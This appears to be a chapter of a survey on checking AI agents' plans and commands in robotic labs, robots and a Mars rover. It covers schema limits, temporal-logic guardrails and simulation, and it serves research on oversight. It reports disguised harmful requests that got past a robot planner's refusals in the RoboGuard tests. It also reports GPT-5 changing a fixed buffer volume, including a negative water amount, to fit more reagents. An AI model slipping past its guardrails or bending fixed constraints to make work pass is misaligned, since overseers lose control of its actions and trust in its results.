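The schema allows 0 to 2,000 nanolitres of each ingredient and requires four replicates. It rejects the second mixture, which contains 8,000 nanolitres of one ingredient, and returns an error message with the field and the limit. The agent changes 8000 to 800, and the request passes. The laboratory's software then assigns the eight reactions to wells, chooses the dispensers and plans the robot's movements. The schema has no field for movements, so the agent cannot direct the robot into an obstacle.

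If the agent had changed 8000 to 400, the request would also have passed, but the two mixtures would have been identical and the experiment could not have answered the question. The schema's author could add a rule that mixtures must differ. But a request that raised both the ribose and the glucose would satisfy this rule, and the experiment still would not show which one had made the difference.

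A form like this also avoids a problem at the trapped-ion laboratory, where the simulator cannot follow every path a script might take after a measurement. This request has no loops or conditions, so the software can check every value before anything moves. An error in the software that carries out requests could affect every request, but the laboratory can test that software once and keep using it.

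### GPT-5 designs plates for a robotic laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a large trial of this approach in February 2026. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to perform *cell-free protein synthesis*. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and *lysate* (the contents of broken cells) instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can measure how much of it each reaction made.

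GPT-5 filled in the description of each 384-well plate. A plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, with standards and controls in the other wells. Ginkgo's software converted the description into machine instructions, its robots ran the plate, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The work took six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, but the six rounds in the paper add up to 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, and neither source explains the difference.

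Every design had to pass a schema before the robots ran it. The schema enforced:

- the plate layout, including the number and position of the controls
- the number of replicates for each mixture
- the use of available reagents only, in permitted volumes

Each reaction had a volume of 20 microlitres. Buffer, DNA and lysate took up 9, which left GPT-5 with 11 for the other ingredients.

Smith and colleagues do not say how many designs the schema rejected. They had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed because some would fail. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, then scored the valid designs. The scoring had no obvious benefit, since the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs also fell in two later rounds without it.

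The schema passed two plates that the team later found to be seriously flawed. In one, GPT-5 changed the fixed buffer volume to make room for more ingredients, and the reactions exceeded 20 microlitres. The team then tightened the schema. Joy Jiao of OpenAI was probably describing the same incident when telling Scientific American that the model had set the amount of water to a negative number to fit in more reagents.

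The other flawed plate came from code that GPT-5 had written to fill in the form. The code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so every well received only glucose and ribose apart from the fixed ingredients, and no reaction made any protein. Like the request with two identical mixtures, this one followed the form's rules but was pointless.

Two plates out of 480 is 0.4%, but this figure counts only fundamental flaws that people noticed afterwards, not plates of poorly chosen mixtures. The team did not run GPT-5 without the schema, so the study does not show how many errors the schema prevented.

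### What the 40% cost reduction compares

The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, about 40% less than the $698 per gram for a recipe that Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University published in 2025. That recipe cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein per litre. Both per-gram costs cover DNA, lysate and chemicals at the same unit prices, but not labour or equipment.

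The $698 figure comes from the published results, not a new run at Ginkgo, so differences in materials or technique may account for part of the gap. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand, where reactions get more oxygen than in plates. The mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates that GPT-5 had designed.

OpenAI acknowledges that the result concerns one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine of the twelve.

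People chose the problem, wrote all the machine protocols, and prepared and loaded the reagents. In the first round, repeats of the same reaction varied by more than 40%, which GPT-5 pointed out in its notes. Ginkgo's staff changed several stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after several changes at once. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) points out that GPT-5 gained internet access, a computer and Jewett's paper just as the staff introduced better DNA and lysate. So the study cannot separate GPT-5's contribution from the rest. Jewett told *Nature* that the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own. But GPT-5 had suggested one of his central ideas, a cheaper form of the building blocks of RNA, before it received his paper. All the study's authors are current or former employees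 of the two companies that funded it.

### Recipes for X-ray mirrors

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Zhejiang University in China that had more freedom than GPT-5 had at Ginkgo. It wrote recipes, including loops and waits, in the control language of a coating machine. The machine uses *sputtering*, which knocks atoms off a block of material so that they settle on a surface. The agent had to build mirrors from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. Claude Fable 5.1 was the agent for every mirror the team scored.

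The agent used a fixed set of tools to read the machine's state and to validate, upload, start or abort a recipe. Its access key did not allow direct commands to individual devices, and its commands passed through the same interlocks as those from the operators' control panels. Nobody has deliberately tried to get around these protections.

The team measured the finished mirrors because none of these checks can predict whether a recipe will produce a good one. The angles at which a mirror strongly reflects X-rays show how thick its layer pairs are. Before making any mirrors, the team decided that the average thickness had to be within 3% of the target. People entered the measurements in a record that the agent could not change.

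According to the laboratory's records, carbon built up at 0.04030 nanometres per second. Each carbon layer had to be 5.38 nanometres thick, so the agent set an exposure of 133.4 seconds. The recipe passed validation, but the layer pairs came out about 20% too thick because carbon was now building up faster than the records indicated. A second mirror from the same recipe gave nearly the same result. From the two measurements, the agent fitted a new formula:

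```
thickness = rate × (time − 6.07 seconds)
```

With a fitted rate of 0.05516 nanometres per second, the exposure for carbon became 5.38 / 0.05516 + 6.07, or about 103.6 seconds. The agent also lengthened the ruthenium exposure, and adjusted both times again for the last mirror:

| Mirror | Carbon exposure per layer | Thickness of a pair | Difference from target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
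| 1 | 133.4 s | 8.254 nm | 20.5% | Failed |
| 2 | 133.4 s | 8.191 nm | 19.6% | Failed |
| 3 | 103.6 s | 6.695 nm | 2.26% | Passed |
| 4 | 103.0 s | 6.796 nm | 0.79% | Passed |

The team had also asked for a ruthenium base 19.7 nanometres thick beneath the layer pairs in each mirror, but the pass limit did not cover the base's thickness. The base was only about 13 nanometres thick in all four mirrors, including the two that passed. The agent had measurements showing the shortfall but judged them unreliable and kept the same exposure time.

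The software also accepted runs that could not have worked. An operator once forgot to load the glass, and the machine completed the whole recipe on an empty holder because it has no sensor to detect missing glass. The machine's configuration file had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves swapped, so recipes from earlier rehearsals matched the file but were wrong for the real machine. A researcher noticed the swap before the agent made any mirrors.

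The validator rejected valid recipes if their comments contained certain punctuation marks, and it accepted misspelled parameter names, which then caused failures during the run. Even when the control software accepts a command, the device may not carry it out, so the agent has to read the device's state afterwards, as the lift program has to read the gripper's sensor. Reading the state was not enough in the first session, because the power-supply readings were out of date, so the agent could not see that the supplies were delivering no voltage.

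The team had planned to make a mirror from a recipe written by a person but did not. The study therefore shows that the agent could correct its recipe from measurements, but not how it compares with an experienced operator. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software.

### Limits on each microscope command

A schema can also check commands one at a time. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) proposes this for electron microscopes, using software that offers an agent 30 tools, each with its own schema. When dos Reis and Dravid told an agent to tilt the sample stage to 95 degrees, it sent that value. The schema rejected the command because the limit is 80 degrees, and the agent reported this and suggested an angle within the range.

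The study used only a simulated microscope. The software passed all 120 tests, which shows that it enforces the limits as written, but the tests don't show whether those limits suit a real instrument. In another 15 tests, a small language model had to choose the right tools and use them in the right order. Qwen2.5 7B passed between 12 and 15, depending on the run. It failed when it took steps in the wrong order, which a schema that checks each command separately cannot detect. Five models each passed all 15 tests in a single run, which is too little evidence to compare them.

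The study describes its method as "bounded execution" rather than as safety. A laboratory would still need interlocks, operator approval for risky actions, and a way to predict damage from the electron beam, since an exposure within the schema's limits could ruin a delicate sample.

### Limits on a whole series of measurements

A chemistry laboratory in Toronto approves limits for a whole series of measurements at once. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a researcher approves the goal, the measurement method, the amount to inject, the eligible samples and the maximum number of injections. The agent, Claude Opus 5, can then choose and submit measurements without asking for approval each time.

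The researchers tested this on a plate of 28 samples to find which of six oxidising agents, at which of four doses, produced the most dye. People prepared the plate. The agent chose the order in which an instrument would analyse the samples, and it interpreted the results. Its ranking agreed with a separate analysis in the manufacturer's software, except for differences too small to measure reliably. Chemists confirmed that it had identified the dye correctly.

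The agent made 465 tool calls, of which the software refused or deferred 12:

| Reason | Calls |
|---|---|
| Same call repeated | 3 |
| Sample already in the queue | 3 |
| Instrument in use by another session | 2 |
| Series of measurements already created | 2 |
| Researcher had not yet switched on execution | 1 |
| Queue full | 1 |

These checks mostly prevented scheduling conflicts and duplicate work. The agent never requested an unapproved method, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the restriction to approved methods works. The software does not check whether an experiment is chemically hazardous, and nobody tested the emergency stop.

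Because the researcher eventually asked for every sample, the trial did not show how well the agent chooses when it can measure only some of them. So the team replayed the stored results in 23 simulated series with different injection limits. The agent found the best sample in all 14 series that allowed at least eight injections, usually at about the seventh. If the 28 samples were injected in random order, the best one would come up at injection 14.5 on average. But the team did not compare the agent with a simple planned strategy, and all the replays used results from the same plate.

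The limit also seemed to affect how the agent searched. In the one series that allowed 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best sample only on the 21st injection. A high limit may therefore slow the search for the best sample, even if it provides more information about the plate.

### Experiments that the form does not allow

Strict limits can get in the way of ordinary work. About 20 minutes after approving the series in Toronto, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raise the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved series, so the change went directly into the stored record, bypassing the approval step. It did no harm, but it shows that people will work around a laboratory's limits if there is no approved way to change them.

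Ginkgo's staff had a better way to extend their form. GPT-5 could use only the reagents on its list, but it could suggest others in its notes. The staff asked it to rank its suggestions, bought the commercially available ones and added them to the form. Several of these additions, including the cheaper building blocks for RNA, were in the best mixtures. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested were not commercially available, so it never tested them.

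Someone also has to write the software behind each form. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a materials laboratory at Berkeley that needed custom software to connect its 28 devices of 16 types. The paper proposes a common standard in which each instrument publishes its capabilities and physical limits, and a person must approve the exact settings for each hazardous step. The standard has not yet been implemented or tested.

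This effort makes more sense for work that a laboratory repeats often. Ginkgo ran hundreds of plates with much the same procedure, so one schema could cover them all. But a form with fields only for alternating laser pulses would have prevented the trapped-ion agent from switching to continuous cooling, even though the new sequence was safe.

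## Checking robot plans against written safety rules

A fixed form suits work people can describe in advance. But a robot that runs errands in an office building gets requests nobody foresaw, and people and obstacles keep moving around it. Designers often let a language model combine a few basic commands, such as "go to" and "inspect", into a plan for such a robot. Software can then check the plan against safety rules before the robot moves, but only if someone has written the rules in a form the software can read.

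### Two rules as formulas

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) adds operators about time to the "and" (`&`), "not" (`!`) and "if … then" (`->`) of ordinary logic. A formula is true or false of a whole sequence of steps:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G a` | a is true at every step |
| `F a` | a is true now or at some later step |
| `a U b` | b becomes true at some step, and a is true at every step before that |
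| `a W b` | as `a U b`, but b may also never become true, provided a is then true throughout |

Two rules for a robot that moves loads might look like this:

```
Never enter the closed room:        G !goto(closed_room)
Inspect the bay before moving
the load:                           !move(load) W inspect(bay)
```

With `U` in place of `W`, the inspection rule would oblige the robot to inspect the bay even on days when it moves nothing.

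To check a plan, software converts each formula into an *automaton*, a small set of states with rules for moving between them, and feeds it the plan one step at a time. The automaton for the inspection rule starts in a waiting state. An inspection takes it to a state in which the robot may move the load, while moving the load too early takes it to a violation that no later step can undo. Suppose the language model proposes these four steps:

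| Step | Command | Closed-room rule | Inspection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `goto(corridor)` | Holds so far | Waiting |
| 2 | `goto(bay)` | Holds so far | Waiting |
| 3 | `move(load)` | Holds so far | Violated |
| 4 | `inspect(bay)` | Holds | Violated |

The inspection comes too late, so the software rejects the plan. If the model swaps the last two steps, both rules hold. Checking the plan is much less work than model checking a factory program, because the software follows one short plan instead of every possible sequence of inputs.

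Some rules require an action that the robot can take later. "If you open the fridge, close it afterwards" becomes `G (open(fridge) -> F close(fridge))`. No single step breaks this rule, so the software can reject a plan only if the fridge is still open at the end.

### The Safety Chip

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues at Brown University (2023) used formulas like these to supervise GPT-4 as it planned household tasks. A person writes the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the translation. The agent then proposes one action at a time. If an action would break a rule, the software blocks it and GPT-4 writes the agent an explanation. The software also stops the agent from finishing until it has met its obligations.

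The team tested this on 20 tasks in a simulated home, with one to five rules per task. One set of rules concerned only the order in which the agent visited rooms, and the other also covered objects. A run counted as safe if the agent never broke a rule:

| Method | Rooms: task done | Rooms: safe | Objects: task done | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent not told the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
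| Rules in the agent's prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas not checked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-4 broke rules in nearly half of the runs even though the rules were in its prompt. Newer models may follow such rules more reliably. The perfect safety scores follow largely from the design, because the same formulas blocked the agent's actions and defined what counted as safe, and the simulator supplied the true position of every object. Comparing checked and unchecked formulas is more informative, and shows that translation errors made some runs unsafe and stopped others from completing their task.

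On a real Spot robot, with two tasks and up to ten rules each, the Safety Chip again scored 100% for safety and completed 98% of the tasks. When the rules were only in the prompt, 34% of runs were safe, and no run with more than five rules was safe. Yang and colleagues assumed for this trial that the checked formulas were correct and that nothing failed mechanically.

Checking a formula is harder than it looks. One rule in the Spot trial was that the robot had to go to the television if it had put the book on the bookshelf. Its formula was:

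```
G (is_on(book, book_shelf) -> F agent_at(television))
```

The English rule requires one visit to the television. Because the book stays on the shelf, the formula requires that at every step from then on, the robot visit the television at that step or later. Taken literally, this means the robot must be at the television at the last step. In the published run, the robot visited the television and finished at a statue without a reported violation, so the software apparently applied the rule less strictly than the formula requires.

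### Formulas for the current scene

An expert cannot check new formulas every time a robot discovers a room. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which writes the formulas while the robot is working. RoboGuard's designer supplies general rules once. In the main experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.

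The robot builds a map as it moves. The map lists the regions it can drive to, the objects it has recognised, and the connections between them. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, receives the rules, the list of robot commands and the current map. It considers each rule in turn, gives a short reason for how the rule applies to this scene, and writes one or more formulas. If the map contains a construction area and a person standing by a section of pavement, the result might be:

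```
Stay away from hazardous areas:     G !goto(construction_area_1)
Do not physically harm anyone:      G !goto(sidewalk_2)
```

This model never receives the user's request, so nothing in the request can make it drop a rule. A separate model receives the request and writes the plan. RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and", converts the result into an automaton, and runs the plan through it.

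The designers want RoboGuard to keep as much of the user's plan as safety allows. They simplified an existing method for reconciling many requirements with different priorities, because RoboGuard has only two, the safety formulas and the plan. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot receives it unchanged. Otherwise, the published algorithm replaces the entire plan with the safety formulas.

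RoboGuard leaves safe plans unchanged, but it discards unsafe plans entirely instead of repairing them step by step. Suppose the plan is to inspect a dock, drive through the construction area and then visit a courtyard. RoboGuard's algorithm discards all three steps, even though dropping the middle one would be the smallest change. The planner then has to propose a new plan. The safety formulas alone can't replace a plan, since a robot that stands still satisfies every prohibition.

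*A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) describes a system that constructs a safe motion for a robot arm. It labels cells in the space around the arm as goals or as unsafe, checks the proposed reach against a formula, and then computes a sequence of arm movements that satisfies the formula. To switch the task from grasping an object to pressing a lift button, the researchers changed only the labels, marking the wall and door frame as unsafe. The robot succeeded in the single trial reported for each task.

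### RoboGuard's results

Ravichandran and colleagues tested whether RoboGuard would stop seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. They wrote ten requests for each kind and ran all 70 in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per condition. GPT-4o also wrote the plans. One set of requests stated the harmful aim plainly, and two others disguised it to get past the planner's own refusals.

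| Requests | Carried out without RoboGuard | Carried out with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, stated plainly | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Harmful, disguised (set A) | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful, disguised (set B) | 92.3% | 2.3% |

The planner refused nearly all the plain requests by itself, so RoboGuard mainly helped with the disguised ones. (The 0.1% is puzzling, because one failure in 210 trials would be about 0.5%.) When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's decisions, its formulas and the robot's map, the rate rose to 5.2%, or 11 trials in 210.

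The researchers then tested RoboGuard on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot carried out all 35 disguised harmful requests without RoboGuard and none with it. With RoboGuard, it still completed all ten safe tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result than in simulation to the simulated scenes being harder. Chance could also explain it, since a system that fails 2.3% of the time would have no failures in 35 trials about 44% of the time.

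The evidence on safe tasks is weaker. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 26%. Most of the tasks, such as finding a seat or checking whether a door was closed, were also easy to tell apart from harmful ones. None required the robot to approach a person, which is where a formula meant to prevent harm is most likely to block a useful task.

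A request can be acceptable under one set of rules but not another. In another simulation, a disaster-response robot had no privacy rule, so that it could look for victims, and a construction-site robot had no rule against entering hazardous areas. Across both versions, RoboGuard let one unsafe plan through and allowed every safe task.

### Where the guarantee ends

RoboGuard guarantees that the robot never receives a plan that breaks the formulas, so unsafe plans got through only when a formula was missing or wrong. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4o to write the formulas without first reasoning about each rule. The rate of unsafe plans in the office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. When they also made the model's output more random, the rate reached 25.7%, although the added randomness had no effect when the model reasoned first.

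A plan can also satisfy a formula while the robot breaks the safety rule behind it. RoboGuard's formulas refer to commands, and its `goto` command finds the shortest route by itself. A plan consisting of `goto(bay)` satisfies `G !goto(closed_room)` even if the shortest route to the bay leads through the closed room. The `inspect` command also drives the robot to whatever it inspects. The robot would break the rule in such cases unless other formulas or the navigation software ruled out the route.

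The instructions for GPT-4o contain a similar weakness. For rules against blocking a place, they suggest a formula of this form:

```
G (goto(exit) -> F !goto(exit))
```

The formula is meant to make the robot move on after driving to the exit. But any other command satisfies it, even one that only sends the user a message, so the robot could stay parked in the doorway. A formula about position, `G (at(exit) -> F !at(exit))`, would require the robot to leave. Most of the Safety Chip's formulas refer to positions and states like this, so the software has to know where the robot and the objects actually are.

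RoboGuard depends on the map for the same reason. In one trial, the robot was asked to find a person and drive into them. The map showed nobody, so no formula applied and RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had detected a person and added them to the map, GPT-4o wrote a new formula and RoboGuard blocked the approach. If the camera had missed the person, there would have been no formula. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, lists reasons why a plan can pass verification and still be unsafe, including out-of-date perception, incomplete descriptions of the scene, missing assumptions about contact, and geometrically impossible movements.

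Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on the map and add that LTL may be the wrong language where continuous motion matters for safety. The formulas above can forbid a region but cannot limit how fast the robot passes someone in a corridor.

### A language model in place of the simulator

A plan that breaks no rule may still fail its task. Developers usually check for this by running the script in a physical simulator, which someone has to set up for each robot. In *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulator with a language model that reads the script and describes what the robot would do.

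In their published example, a drone has to fly a square, starting with five metres forward. The drone faces north, and its coordinates are X for north, Y for east and Z for down. The script increases Y:

```
aw.fly_to([base_position[0], base_position[1] + 5, base_position[2]])
```

The simulating model describes a flight of five metres in the positive Y direction. Another model, the judge, compares this description with the request and finds that the drone went east instead of north. The model that wrote the script then changes it to increase X. The loop ends when the judge finds no mismatch or the attempts run out.

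The researchers compared this method with three alternatives on 20 drone tasks of 6 to 19 actions, three times each. They scored every final script in two physical simulators, AirSim and Gazebo, and counted it as successful only if every action was correct:

| Feedback during repair | AirSim, o3-mini | AirSim, o4-mini | Gazebo, o3-mini | Gazebo, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges the code directly | 43.3% | 33.3% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
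| Physical simulator, results as numbers | 73.3% | 81.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Physical simulator, results in words | 85.0% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| Language model's prediction in words | 85.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Predicting the flight in words did as well as simulating it, and far better than judging the code directly. Prediction and simulation never differed by more than one run in 60.

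The paper also reports that the predictions were 97.5% accurate with o3-mini and 100% with o4-mini. Those figures cover only correct scripts, so they do not show how well the method catches faults. For that, the researchers planted at least one wrong action in a second script for each task and asked the judge about both versions:

| Source of the description | Model | Correct scripts misjudged | Faulty scripts misjudged |
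|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | o3-mini | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Language model | o4-mini | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Physical simulator | o3-mini | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Physical simulator | o4-mini | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Most of the mistakes probably come from the judge, since the error rates are nearly the same with a physical simulator. If every misjudged faulty script counts as accepted, about 4% of the scripts the o4-mini version accepts would be wrong when the agent is right 70% of the time, and about 17% when the agent is right 30% of the time. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

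On real hardware, 21 or 22 of 24 drone flights were free of errors, depending on the model, as were 21 of 24 runs with a small ground vehicle.

### What a text prediction leaves out

A language model that reads `fly_to` predicts that the drone will arrive, without accounting for wind, momentum or battery charge unless someone describes them. The drone tasks took place in open air, where a physical simulator produces few unexpected results, so the equal scores are weak evidence about cluttered rooms or objects that slip. The script that waits half a second for the gripper would probably pass, because its text describes the gripper closing and then the lift rising.

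A physical simulator also calculates positions, while a language model has to work them out from the text. The drone scripts were short, but in a script with a long loop, like the laser pulses that grew stronger on each pass, the model would have to track a changing number without error. The wording also varies. Wang and colleagues found that the model sometimes described flying five metres south as going "back" in the north-south direction, which a person would understand but the judge could misread.

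Mistakes in a language model's instructions are easy to overlook. The published instructions define positive Y as east, but one worked example reverses the directions, describing a script that increases Y as flying west. If the researchers used this version, the models must usually have followed the definition and ignored the example. The instructions do matter, because the success rate with o4-mini fell from 91.7% to 68.3% when the researchers removed both the coordinate rules and the examples. A new robot therefore still needs carefully prepared instructions, although writing a page of them takes less work than building a simulator.

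The writer, the simulator and the judge also ran on the same model, so all three can share a misreading, just as the factory program and its generated properties can. A physical simulator would show the drone flying the wrong way.

*Verify2Act* (2026) predicts how a scene will change using a neural network trained on 20,000 simulated episodes of a small robot arm picking up and placing blocks. The network learns from examples of movement instead of from text, but it covers only three kinds of pick-and-place action. On simulated plans that it had not seen in training, it ranked the correct plan first in 96.5% of cases. This is easier than deciding whether a single plan is good enough to run, because the correct plan is always among the choices.

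### Programs that change while the robot moves

These checks are all simplest when the agent writes its program once, before the robot moves, but *VLCP* (2026) suggests that this is a poor way to control a robot arm. Its model rewrites the control code every 50 steps, based on a new observation of the scene. In simulation, with exact object positions supplied, the system completed 35.1% of its tasks (95% interval 24.0% to 48.1%). It completed almost none when it wrote the code only once, at the start. A gate for such a robot has to check every new version while the arm is in use, which leaves no time for a person to read the code and little for a slow simulation. RoboGuard comes closer to meeting this need because it uses one model call per check and already repeats the check as the map changes.

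Symbolic checks can also help a robot complete its task. Liu, Nan Fernandez-Ayala and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Neuro–Symbolic Planning and Commissioning* that their planner for industrial robots outperformed ten alternatives and needed its symbolic verification step to do so.

Operating the controls of household appliances remains difficult even with feedback. *Scaling Manual-Grounded Appliance Manipulation with Data Synthesis and Unified Planning* (2026) presents AppliancePlan, a model that reads an appliance's manual, plans which controls to use and corrects the plan as it goes. It completed 28.07% of tasks, compared with 4.08% for the best of the other models tested. A check against general safety rules would catch few of the remaining failures, because errors such as setting the wrong programme on a washing machine are harmless and don't break those rules.

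## Digital twins for a Mars rover and a laboratory heater

A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so operators on Earth cannot stop it when it is about to drive into sand. They have to test the whole plan before sending it, and one way is to run it on a digital twin, which has to predict the entire drive accurately. A laboratory controller can instead use a twin to test one small action at a time while the equipment runs. This twin has to track the equipment, which keeps changing while the language model works out its next action.

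### A route written from orbital images

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates Perseverance, a rover that landed in Mars's Jezero Crater in 2021. Human drivers normally plan its routes as a chain of *waypoints*, fixed locations, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts following new instructions. A mistake can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand and was never freed.

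JPL's engineers had Claude write the waypoints for two of the Perseverance rover's drives in December 2025. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the work, but neither names the version of Claude. The engineers first gave Claude data and advice from years of driving. Claude then examined pictures from HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path that avoided the hazards, then critiqued and revised the path. It wrote the result in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based command language that dates from an earlier Mars mission.

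JPL ran the commands through its digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The number of variables gives little indication of how well the twin represents the ground, because every simulated reading can look normal even when the simulated sand is firmer than the real sand.

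### What the drivers changed

The engineers then reviewed the plan and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. One was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, which Claude had seen only from orbit. Ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic credits this change to the drivers' review, not the twin. A simulation built only from the orbital data would have shown the ripples just as poorly.

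NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that the drivers also set the opening stretch of the second route themselves, using pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. JPL's announcement overstates Claude's independence by describing the route as created "without the input of human route planners".

Perseverance's navigation software, AutoNav, also protects against a bad plan by detecting obstacles with the rover's cameras and steering around them between waypoints. On the second drive, it could choose routes only inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the software comparing possible paths during the drive and taking a route that differed from the planned line. AutoNav can therefore avoid a rock that neither Claude nor the twin had any record of. At Snowdrift Peak in 2023, on a route planned by humans,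 it avoided rocks that were missing from the orbital images (Loupia, 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*).

### Two successful drives

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. With only two drives, both successful, the failure rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. People had corrected Claude's plan before the drives, and AutoNav was steering, so it is unknown how the original plan would have performed. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports how many faults the twin found, so its false acceptance and false rejection rates are also unknown.

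The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend planning routes. They have not published timings, and it is unclear whether the estimate includes the time needed to review Claude's work.

There is little sign of regular use since then. Loupia's account from August 2026 mentions no AI-planned drives after December. In October 2026, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations still said the team was "exploring" generative planning as a way to direct AutoNav (Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*).

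### Ground that looked easy

Human planners have also misjudged the terrain. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the rover's climb up the rim of Jezero Crater, which began on a hill with a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. The planners expected an easy drive because the slope was moderate and the surface looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil turned out to be much looser, and many drives stopped early with a fault, even after the team had allowed more wheel slip. The rover eventually got up by driving across the slope, sometimes backwards, to a rockier side of the hill.

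Slip is the share of the wheels' travel that produces no movement:

slip = 1 − (distance moved / distance the wheels turned)

At a later site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, so a ten-metre drive segment would move the rover less than 0.6 metres. The science team gave up on the site and sent the rover elsewhere.

Claude's plan relied on the same two kinds of evidence, appearance and slope, and neither measures how well the ground grips a wheel. A twin needs a value for that grip, and on new ground an engineer has to estimate it. The rover can measure slip only once it is driving. It compares successive camera images to work out how far it has really moved, a method called *visual odometry*, and stops if the slip is above its limit. Stopping delays the drive because the drivers need to study the results and send a new plan, but it can keep the rover from digging itself in.

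Visual odometry can fail as well. One 75-metre stretch near the top of the rim was so featureless that the software could find nothing to track. It failed 34 times there, 42% of all its failures on the mission up to December 2025. The first two of the three drives across the stretch ended in faults. For the third, the drivers switched off the usual response to such failures and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because, according to its design specifications, the rover can still free itself after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. They also judged the risk of sinking to be low because the ground was firm.

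### Proposing, simulating and trying again

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a study from Imperial College London, describes a control system that uses a simulation while equipment is running. One language-model agent monitors the plant and another proposes an action. A simulation tests the action, and a validator checks the outcome against the plant's limits. If the action fails, a further agent uses the validator's report to write new instructions for the next attempt. When the attempts run out, the system is designed to hand control to a cautious fallback program or a human operator.

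They first tested the loop on *state machines*, which are lists of the conditions a plant can be in and the permitted moves between them. This invented example describes recovery from a fault:

```
fault:   cool
cool:    drain, refill
drain:   refill
refill:  normal
```

Suppose the model proposes the path `fault`, `cool`, `normal`. The simulation follows the path and stops with an error at the second move, because `cool` leads only to `drain` or `refill`. The model receives the error and proposes `fault`, `cool`, `refill`, `normal`, which is valid.

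The real test used random machines with 4 to 25 states, whose states were only numbers. Vyas and Mercangöz give the total as 180, but their results list ten sizes with 20 machines each, which makes 200. These rates are averages over the ten sizes:

| Model | Valid path at first | Valid path within five retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 53% | 61% |

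Llama often repeated a path it had already tried, despite instructions not to. On the largest machines, it gave a valid path 25% of the time at first and 30% after the retries. If the problems had been equally hard and the six attempts independent, it would have found a valid path 82% of the time.

The check is reliable here because the list of moves defines the task completely, with no physical plant behind it. In a real plant, a drain valve could stick and the path would still pass the check. A standard search algorithm can find the shortest path through such a list without a language model. GPT-4o's paths averaged up to half a step longer than the shortest, depending on the size of the machine.

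### Two heaters and a conventional controller

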